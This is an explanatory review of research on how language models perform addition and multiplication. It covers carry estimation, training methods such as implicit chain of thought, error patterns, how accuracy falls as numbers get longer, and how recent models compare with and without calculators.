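Adding two numbers without writing any steps becomes much harder when the answer is several tokens long, because a carry from the last column can change the first digit the model writes, as in 4999 + 5001.

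A model usually needs only the next column or two to determine whether there is a carry. If the next column's digits sum to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, there isn't. If they sum to 9, which happens for 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the carry depends on the column after that. The next column alone therefore determines the carry in 90% of cases, the next two in 99%, and the next three in 99.9%.

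A short lookahead would work well on short sums and fail on long ones. A model that looked one column ahead, and guessed when that column didn't settle the carry, would get about 5% of columns wrong, enough to make most 50-digit sums wrong. Qwen3-32B's scores on long additions fitted a similar error rate of 4% per column, though the match could be a coincidence.

Adding three numbers is harder because the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. The next column's digits therefore don't determine its outgoing carry when their sum ends in 8 or 9. That doubles the share of undetermined cases to 20%, which helps explain why *The Lookahead Limitation* focuses on sums of more than two numbers.

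In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic alone and plotted its attention during five-digit addition. Each attention head concentrated on only three neighbouring digits, too few to follow a long chain of carries. LLMs have dozens of layers and can combine information from further away, so this result only illustrates the problem.

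### Carries as a noisy estimate

Instead of following the chain of carries step by step, a network could estimate the combined effect of all the columns to the right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models do this, but not precisely enough. They studied Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Their account depends on a quantity called the carry potential. For the column at position $p$, it is

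$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \frac{r_{p+3}}{1000} + \cdots$$

where $r_{p+1}$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_{p+2}$ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding the potential down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, and adding the carry gives the 6 of 651.

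Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds an imprecise version of this number, $\Phi_p + \varepsilon$, and rounds it down. The error $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Turning a continuous quantity into a whole number is called quantisation, hence the name "noisy quantisation". Only a large error would change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but a small one can push a potential of 1.96 past 2 and make the digit one too high.

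If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the probability of a mistake is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The best fit for Qwen3-4B was $\sigma \approx 0.05$. With more numbers to add, it rose to about 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The formula then gives these error rates:

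| Carry potential | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | about 0% | about 0% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.96 | 21% | 37% | 44% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The observed mistakes followed this pattern, with peaks near whole numbers and very few halfway between them. For sums of three numbers, the curve explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors ($R^2 = 0.80$). The fit was somewhat weaker for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. The curve applies mainly to the middle columns, as the first and last digits show different patterns. Bolton and colleagues found that the account does not apply to multiplication.

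The geometry of the network's activity also supports this. Wen and colleagues mapped the final layer's activity just before the model wrote a digit and found ten clusters, one for each digit. Within each cluster, the points were grouped by the incoming carry. Points with the same column sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. If a column sums to 1, for example, the path runs from the digit 1 with no carry to 2 with a carry of 1 and 3 with a carry of 2. The wrong answers mostly lay between clusters, where the carry was ambiguous.

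Pushing the activity along one of these paths changed the digit, and states near a boundary needed a smaller push than states deep inside a cluster. The account predicts this, but the published comparison covers only four example states.

In a second, more informative test, Wen and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the network's activity, then rebuilt each digit from the two readings whenever they disagreed with the model's output. This got 86.7% of digits right. Supplying the true column sum raised the figure to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry instead raised it to 96.0%. So the carry accounts for more of the errors, and the model usually represents the column sum correctly even when it writes the wrong digit.

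"Noise" here means imprecision that varies from one sum to another, not randomness. The researchers always took the model's most probable digit, so the same sum should give the same mistake every time.

In a sum of two numbers, the account also predicts the close-carry errors that commercial models make. A column that totals 9 gives the column to its left a potential from 0.9 up to 1, and a column that totals 10 gives it a potential from 1 up to 1.1, so close carries are the cases nearest the threshold. But a short lookahead would cause errors in the same places, because ignoring everything beyond the next two columns changes the potential by less than 0.02, which matters only very close to a whole number. The position of the errors can't show whether a model uses all the columns imprecisely or leaves out the distant ones.

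### Do these accounts conflict?

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the process. The dials describe how a model stores numbers, and the partial rules describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules and also uses the dial with period 10. Noisy quantisation concerns a later problem, choosing one digit of a long answer when the carry is uncertain.

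Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for the tens and hundreds, whereas the trace of Claude showed one path for the overall size. This may be partly because Claude and Llama add differently. The two methods would also be hard to tell apart in these experiments, because without carries, estimating the size well and calculating the tens separately often give the same result. The internal evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and from open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so it's unclear how the much stronger models of late 2026 add.

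The one real disagreement is over whether GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B run an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that they do, while Nikankin and colleagues say that they don't. Both teams studied both models, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The answer depends on how the models combine two stored numbers into one, a step that nobody has isolated. If the MLPs combine the waves by a general formula, the method should work for every pair of numbers that the model stores as waves. If thousands of neurons each cover a small region of sums learned in training, it will work only for sums that the neurons cover well.

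## Why multiplication is harder to learn than addition

Adding two numbers involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 in each column, but multiplying them involves far more. To work out 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652 by hand, a pupil multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives 16 small products. Each product belongs to one column of the answer. For example, the 2 in 1234 stands for 200 and the 7 in 5678 stands for 70, so 2 × 7 = 14 is a number of thousands.

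| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

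Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, express the same steps as formulas. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the right. Column $k$ then has a sum $s_k$, a total $t_k$, an answer digit $c_k$ and an outgoing carry $r_k$:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad t_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{t_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

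The thousands digit depends directly on four of the 16 single-digit products, and on six more through the carry from the right. Digits farther left depend on even more of them. The first digit is still easy to estimate, because the first two digits of each number place this product between 6.7 and 7.5 million, but the middle digits can't be estimated this way.

The carries are also harder to predict. With four-digit numbers, they can be as large as 35. When adding two numbers, the digits in the column to the right are usually enough to determine the carry. In this product, the hundreds column sums to 61 before any carry is added, so it passes on a 6 if the carry it receives is 8 or less, and a 7 if that carry is 9 or more.

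In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured how much knowing one or two input digits reduces the uncertainty about each digit of the answer. In four-digit multiplication, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the answer, and their first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty about the answer's first digit. But the last digits remove only 10% of the uncertainty about the tens digit, and no pair of input digits removes more than 1% for any of the four middle digits.

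### The failures of 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2023 on products of two three-digit numbers. GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT 55%. To see whether practice would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to three digits by three and four digits by two. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones.

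Training on problems with the steps written out produced the same pattern, as did continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off. The longer training cost about $50,000 for the version without written steps. To check whether tokenization was to blame, the researchers trained GPT2-XL from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It still failed at three-digit problems.

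In the written working, the models usually got single steps right but failed to combine them. For example, when asked for 983 × 43, a network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) correctly found all six partial products (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. It had to add all six numbers without writing any intermediate totals.

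On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from GPT-3's training on written steps, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation and concluded that the models relied largely on pattern matching. But they acknowledged that a transformer can, in principle, represent the whole calculation, so their experiments did not show whether the networks were unable to multiply or had just not learned to.

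### One small network, two kinds of training

Bai and colleagues addressed that question by training the same network in two ways to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network was a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. It started with random weights, so it had no earlier knowledge of language or arithmetic. All the numbers, including the answer, were written with the units digit first, so the network did not have to write the leading digits before working out the carries.

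The standard training data contained 80,800 problems with their answers but no intermediate steps. The network got less than 1% of new problems completely right, and only about 1% of the problems it had trained on. About 81% of its digits were correct, so a typical answer had one or two wrong digits. Accuracy was no better after 60 passes through the examples than after 13. A network with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer did no better.

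The other method was implicit chain of thought, which teaches a network with written steps but makes it answer without them. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, first did this by training one network to predict the internal activity of another that wrote out its working. Bai and colleagues used the simpler version that Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed. The network first learns to write all the working, then has to manage with less and less of it. For 12 × 34, the training text would change roughly like this, ignoring the reversed digits:

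```
Full working      12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408
Some removed      12 × 34 =      360 = 408
All removed       12 × 34 =            408
```

Bai and colleagues removed the leftmost eight remaining tokens of working after each round of training. By the end, their network, like the one with standard training, received only the two numbers and produced only the answer. It got all 1,000 test problems right.

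The two networks had the same design and size. The successful one received more information during training, but it had no extra layers or written steps in the test. A two-layer network is therefore large enough to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, but standard training did not produce weights that do it.

### How the successful network multiplies

The successful network stores pairs of digits as it reads the problem and retrieves them when it writes the answer. In the first layer, each attention head usually attends to two digits, one from each number, and stores information about them at the current position. Before the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs needed for that digit from the positions where they are stored.

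The hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678 depends on the digit pairs 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6. In the average attention pattern, the first pair is available at the position of the 8, and the other two at the position of the 6. The second-layer heads read from both positions and from a later one that holds the pairs for the tens column, which affect the carry.

A head stores a weighted mix of the codes for the two digits. Different pairs produce different mixes, so the mix identifies which digits later parts of the network should multiply. The codes resemble the dials in GPT-J and have periods of 2, 5 and 10. In a three-dimensional plot, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another parallel to it. The network with standard training showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

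Two tests support this account. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the score for each answer digit. In the successful network, digits on the right affected the middle of the answer, as multiplication requires, while the other network lacked many of these links. They also fitted a linear formula to each network's internal activity to predict the column total $t_k$, and the predictions were much more accurate for the successful network. The evidence for the storage route is mainly attention maps averaged over 1,000 problems, which show which positions the heads attend to but not how the network uses that information.

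### Why standard training gets stuck

Training repeatedly measures the error on some examples and makes a small change to the weights to reduce it. At a local optimum, no small change reduces the error further, even though very different weights would work much better. Bai and colleagues concluded that standard training had reached such a point.

This conclusion rests on the order in which the network learned the digits. It quickly learned the units, the tens and the first digit, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits from thousands to millions. All the remaining error came from those four digits, so they drove every change to the weights, yet the error stayed flat. A flat error doesn't prove that no small change to the weights would help, but the longer training and the larger network stalled in the same way.

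A likely reason is that a network must combine nearly all the parts of a multiplication correctly before its predictions improve much. Suppose it has found three of the four products in the thousands column of 1234 × 5678: 20, 18 and 14. They add up to 52, but the missing product and the carry could still make the last digit of the column's total anything from 0 to 9.

Bai and colleagues then gave the two-layer network a target that rewards partial progress. During training, it had to predict the column total $t_k$ as well as the answer digit. They attached a simple linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and added its squared error to the usual measure:

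$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{digits}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^{h} - t_k\right)^2$$

Here $z_k^{h}$ is the prediction from head $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra target. In the thousands column, where the correct total is 66, a prediction of 52 has a smaller error than one of 38, so each product that the network learns to include can now reduce the error.

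With this target, the network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written working. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. Its attention showed a similar pattern of storing and retrieving pairs, and one head attended to all the necessary digits at once. This is the strongest evidence that the failure came from standard training more than from the network's capacity. But the fix requires someone to know which intermediate quantity matters, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs works only for this task.

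### How much depends on the set-up

Not all transformers that multiply without written steps score below 1%. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pre-trained model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 four-digit problems. It got 29% right with standard training and 100% with implicit chain of thought. They also list a score of 95% for MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained without written steps.

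The spacing of the digits can also affect accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks from scratch on a million four-digit problems, with the answers written from the left. With a space token between digits, three training runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%. Without spaces, the one run reached 1%.

| Network | Training on four-digit problems | Correct |
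|---|---|---|
| 2 or 12 layers (Bai and colleagues) | answers only | under 1% |
| 2 layers (Bai and colleagues) | implicit chain of thought | 100% |
| 2 layers (Bai and colleagues) | answers and column totals | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | answers only | 29% |
| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | implicit chain of thought | 100% |
| 6 layers, no spaces (Satariyan and colleagues) | answers only | 1% |
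| 6 layers, with spaces (Satariyan and colleagues) | answers only | 78–89% |

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the network a free position to work out the next digit. Without it, one position has to both represent the current digit and predict the next. Their best network seems to use the space this way. At the space before the thousands digit, its activity represents the carry as an angle on a ring. When they copied in this activity from another problem with a similar column sum but a different carry, the digit changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. However, spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the researchers have not yet tested which advantage matters.

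Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes Bai and colleagues' diagnosis, arguing that distant digits matter only because the problem is written as a single line and the network has to solve it in a fixed number of steps. Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a cellular automaton, which repeatedly updates each cell using only its neighbours. The automaton had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, yet it got every test problem right, including those with 4,096-bit numbers (about 1,230 decimal digits).

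Wei's result shows how simple the procedure is when a system can repeat it as often as it needs to. But the grid already contains all the digit products, and training supplied the correct next state after every step. A transformer given the same grid learned each step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the steps on larger grids. Wei's result therefore supports attributing the difficulty to the layout and the network's design as well as the training. It is consistent with the finding that better training lets a two-layer transformer multiply numbers of a fixed length.

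That finding weakens one argument from *Faith and Fate*. GPT2-XL failed on numbers of the same length as those in its training, but this is weak evidence about what transformers can do, because a much smaller one can succeed with better training. The newer results don't show whether better training would also fix GPT-3's failure on problems larger than those in its training. Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues trained on every size they tested. The GPT-2 Small that Deng and colleagues trained reached 99% on nine-digit numbers but couldn't absorb all the working for 11-digit ones, so capacity does eventually become a limit.

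These experiments provide little evidence about frontier systems. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an article about the work of Bai and colleagues, claims that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication because they lack an architecture that can store intermediate results. The experiments don't support that explanation, since a model with the same two-layer design learned to store them. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work on systems such as GPT-4 for the claim about large models, and note that some newer proprietary models can multiply four-digit numbers, perhaps with tools. The perfect scores in *LLM Mental Math*'s small test also suggest that the claim is out of date.

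### Wrong digits that are still odd or even

Small general-purpose models still make many multiplication mistakes, and these often differ from their addition mistakes. Bolton and colleagues at the University of Bristol gave five such models 16,991 problems, ranging from single digits to three digits by four. In Qwen3.5-2B, wrong digits in the tens column usually had the correct parity (odd or even). If the correct digit was 6, for example, the model was far more likely to write 4 or 8 than 5 or 7.

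| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

A wrong digit chosen at random would have the right parity about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. Llama and Gemma are close to that figure. Qwen3.5-2B got the parity right in 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong digits, far more than chance could explain. A preference for even digits explains much of the pattern in the units column, where three quarters of the correct digits are even, but it can't fully explain the result, because only 54% of the correct digits in the tens column are even.

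The mistakes in long addition that fit the noisy-quantisation account are off by one, which always changes an odd digit to an even one or the reverse. So Qwen3.5-2B's mistakes in the tens column of products are almost the opposite kind. Bolton and colleagues fitted the addition formula to the model's two-digit by two-digit products and got an $R^2$ of −1.74, which is worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Mistakes near the front of long products are more like those in addition. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of the wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% were.

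A possible explanation is that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. The dials for numbers would allow this, because a model that reads the dial with period 2 correctly but misreads the one with period 5 will be wrong by an even amount. Parity also needs less information, since a product of two digits is odd only when both digits are odd. Bolton and colleagues haven't yet tested this idea inside the network.

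The pattern does not seem to be general to multiplication. Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than the 2B model but preserved parity much less often. Tokenization alone can't explain why the model families differ, since Gemma also uses one token per digit, and putting spaces between the digits did not produce the pattern in Llama. Gemma and Llama may have been too inaccurate to show it. But the networks that Satariyan and colleagues trained only on multiplication were much more accurate, and their remaining mistakes were almost always off by one.

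## What written steps and calculators change

A two-layer network needed special training to multiply without written steps. Chatbots can more easily write the steps down or pass the calculation to software. Both methods make long calculations much more reliable, but some errors remain.

### Why writing the steps down helps

Written steps let a model compute beyond the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, because each new pass can start from the results already in the text. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, point out that the written tokens provide a memory the network can update as it works, which it otherwise lacks.

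The blog post *are llms any good at mental math* shows how OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high approached 1,234,567 × 8,901,234. It split the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234. To multiply 1,234,567 by 89, it multiplied by 90, which gave 111,111,030, and then subtracted 1,234,567 to get 109,876,463. Each step needed only a short operation on numbers already in the text.

Writing a result down can also remove small errors. The activity inside a network is continuous and slightly imprecise, but the output has to be a definite token, such as a 7. If the imprecision is too small to change the digit, it disappears when the model writes the 7. Raju and Netrapalli suggest this is why models can be perfect on short tasks.

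Without written steps, accuracy falls quickly as the numbers get longer. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right with no written reasoning, but even frontier models cannot compute five-digit products this way.

Each written step also has to be small enough for the network to do reliably. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* compared two ways of writing out a division. The first required the network to guess large multiples of the divisor, and no version got more than 20% of divisions right, even with 20 times as much training. The second was ordinary long division. For 3024 ÷ 6, the network divides 30 by 6 to get 5, brings down the 2 to get 0 with 2 left over, then brings down the 4 and divides 24 by 6 to get 4, so the answer is 504.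 With this layout, accuracy reached 86.7% on a larger test, though the order of the training material also changed, so the layout may not explain all of the improvement. Accuracy was still zero on four-digit numbers, which were longer than any in the training, so the network had not learned a general method from the written steps.

### Why errors still grow with length

A model can still make a mistake at any written step, and a long calculation has many steps. If each of $n$ steps had the same independent chance $p$ of error, the chance of getting them all right would be $(1-p)^n$. Raju and Netrapalli found that this formula fits real models poorly, and they propose another.

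One explanation for errors in long arithmetic problems is that attention is imprecise. To add one column, a model needs only two digits and a carry, but it also attends slightly to other digits in the text. A longer problem has more of these irrelevant digits, so the total error is larger, and the model writes a wrong token when the error passes a threshold. Errors at different steps are related because the model uses the same slightly faulty weights throughout the answer.

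In the formula, $c$ is the length of the task and $q$ is the number of directions in which the error can point, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Each direction has an error $E_i$, normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma c$ that grows in proportion to the length. These are the errors at the worst point in the answer, so the whole answer is right if their combined size stays below the threshold $\tau$:

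$$a(c) = \Pr\left(E_1^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2\right) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy, $r$ measures the noise, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function. When $q = 2$, the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares this version, with $r = 0.001$, to a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 40.

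| Length of task | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant 1.9% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 91% |
| 10 | 100% | 83% |
| 20 | 92% | 68% |
| 40 | 46% | 46% |
| 80 | 14% | 22% |

Under Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops steeply, whereas with a constant error rate it starts to fall immediately.

They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding, multiplying a number by 7,869 and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They used about 200,000 prompts in total, and the formula fitted well in almost every case. The Tower of Hanoi prompt told the models exactly how to find each move, but accuracy still fell with length, so the models can't have failed because they lacked a method.

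The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where the formula failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. They wrote a prompt that prescribed one method: list the digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits up, add each pair and carry. With this prompt, Pro's results fitted the formula too. It also helped the other two models. According to the fitted curves, Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at about 27 digits instead of 20, and DeepSeek R1's at about 36 instead of 19.

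The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation. Raju and Netrapalli chose $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task, which gives the curve a lot of freedom. A version in which the errors grow with the square root of the length fits about equally well. They also did not look inside the networks to see whether stray attention causes the mistakes. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, and a Google Cloud award supported the experiments.)

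Their explanation that models lose track of which digit they need did lead to a better prompt. The new prompt labels each digit's position by asking Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that 34 becomes $3x + 4$ and 25 becomes $2x + 5$. Their product is $6x^2 + 23x + 20$, and carrying from the right turns the coefficients 6, 23 and 20 into 850. With the ordinary prompt, Flash's fitted accuracy fell to 50% when the second number had about 8 digits, and the stronger Pro model's did so at about 12. With the new prompt, Flash reached about 17 digits before falling to 50%. But the new prompt also told the model to check its conversions carefully and write more steps, so the labels may explain only part of the gain.

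Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, also found that a constant error rate doesn't fit. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools. The tasks were addition, replacing each letter in a string with the next one, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. In all 19 combinations of model and task that they analysed, accuracy fell more sharply than independent errors would predict. They describe the drop with

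$$a(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\, N\, \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $\beta_0$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra step. If $\alpha = 1$, the rate is constant. The fitted values were only slightly higher, from 1.003 to 1.10, but over dozens of steps even a small excess has a large effect. With $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.05$, accuracy would be 95% at 20 steps, 58% at 50 and 2% at 80.

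Three other curves with a similarly steep drop fitted about as well, so the exact formula means little. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so longer problems made the whole reply much longer. This may have made the drop steeper than it would be for a single problem.

These results seem to conflict with those of Bie and colleagues, who found that carrying errors looked largely independent. But both findings could be true, because Bie and colleagues tested only sums with the same number of close carries, which couldn't show whether the error rate rises as sums get longer.

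### How large a product can newer models handle?

Counting digits is a crude way to measure how hard a product is, because zeros make multiplication easier. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, use a measure called arithmetic load:

$$C = \text{total digits} \times \text{non-zero digits}$$

The two numbers in 47 × 36 have four digits in total, all non-zero, so the load is 4 × 4 = 16. In 47 × 60, only three of the four digits are non-zero, so the load is 4 × 3 = 12. If two numbers have the same length and no zeros, the number of single-digit products needed to multiply them by hand is a quarter of the load. The measure ignores carries, but more detailed counts that included them predicted accuracy only slightly better.

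Balter and colleagues tested Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models and fitted a curve to each model's results. For problems in ordinary digits, accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4, 70 for Grok 4.20 and 74 for Qwen3-VL-235B. GPT-5.4's curve is very steep:

| Two numbers without zeros | Arithmetic load | GPT-5.4's fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits each | 36 | 99% |
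| 4 digits each | 64 | 68% |
| 5 digits each | 100 | under 1% |

The researchers also presented the same problems as images and, for some models, as audio. The models recognized the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the mistakes came from calculation. The format still mattered for some models. Grok 4.20's 50% point fell from 70 to 51 when the numbers appeared as words in an image.

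Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues gave it harder problems. Its accuracy began to fall only at a load of around 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each format, while the others took minutes. Balter and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings, but the extra tokens suggest that written working explains much of its lead.

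They also tried to find out which procedure models prefer, but tested only two Qwen models. The candidates were column multiplication, splitting a number into parts (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding then correcting (49 × 51 = 50² − 1). They measured the probability each model assigned to an opening sentence describing each procedure. The sentence for splitting was the most probable for both models, in text and in images.

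This is weak evidence about how the models multiply. The smaller model's preference was slight in text, and the larger one assigned all three openings lower probability than a neutral sentence about solving the problem step by step. A model may also assign high probability to a description without using the method it describes.

Training the models to use one procedure made them less accurate. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on about 1,000 worked examples of each procedure. Across 432 comparisons per model, the smaller model lost 113 correct answers and gained 1, while the larger lost 117 and gained 4. Training on only the format of the working, with no particular procedure, also reduced accuracy overall, so the losses may come from imitating artificial worked examples, whichever procedure they use.

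Other tests show that the reported limit depends on the test. *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026) looks for the first mistake instead of the average score. GPT-5.2 got every product right when both numbers were at most 126 (roughly 16,000 products), but it got 127 × 82 wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models got more than half of the products right with eight-digit numbers, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits. All the models failed at 15 digits.

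Anand's informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, offers a rough comparison over time. Each model has to calculate seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model got the last one right, and OpenAI's reasoning models did best with six out of seven. In June 2026, with five attempts at each product, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 30. Some newer models still did poorly, including Amazon Nova 2 Lite, which scored 10.

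Part of the improvement on the hardest product may come from a correction to the answer key. The correct answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is too large for JavaScript's ordinary numbers to hold exactly, so the 2025 key contained a rounded value and a right answer could have counted as wrong. Anand corrected the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models.

A perfect score is also limited evidence that a model can multiply reliably. The test effectively has only seven questions, because repeating the same product five times reveals little about other products. A model that could solve 65% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of getting all seven right. The questions have also been public since 2025, and the nine-digit one is a well-known curiosity, so the answers may be in newer models' training data.

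Even so, the check gives reason to doubt that the GPT-5.4 curve shows a fixed limit. To score 30 out of 35, GPT-5.4 Mini must have solved at least six of the seven products at least once, including at least two of the three hardest, which have loads of 132, 182 and 324. The curve for the full GPT-5.4 is already close to zero at a load of 100. The smaller model is unlikely to be so much better at multiplication, so the most likely explanation is that it wrote out more steps.

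### Leaving the calculation to software

A model with a calculator only has to set up the calculation and report the result. In Bie and colleagues' test of sums up to 100 digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code and usually wrote a short Python script. It was the only system whose accuracy did not drop substantially on long numbers.

The model still made mistakes. Sometimes it tried to add the numbers itself instead of running code, and sometimes it ran the code but copied the result incorrectly. Copying a 100-digit number is much easier than calculating one, but it is still long and repetitive, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A user who wants to be sure should therefore check the program's own output as well as the model's reply.

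This comparison used a model from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the leading models of late 2026. It also covered only problems that were already written as sums. With everyday questions, the model often has to decide what to calculate, even when it has a calculator.

In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested this kind of question in *The ORCA Benchmark*, giving five chatbots 500 practical problems in subjects such as finance, health and physics through the companies' own chat or developer interfaces. No chatbot got more than 63% right.

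| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |

Four of the seven researchers work for Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators. The researchers took the correct answers from the company's calculators and recommend combining language models with dedicated calculation software, so they had an interest in low scores. They also left out the easiest questions and required answers to match the calculator to the last displayed digit.

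A calculator would have prevented an error ChatGPT-5 made when asked for the odds of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76. The model miscalculated the number of possible draws and gave the odds as 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521.

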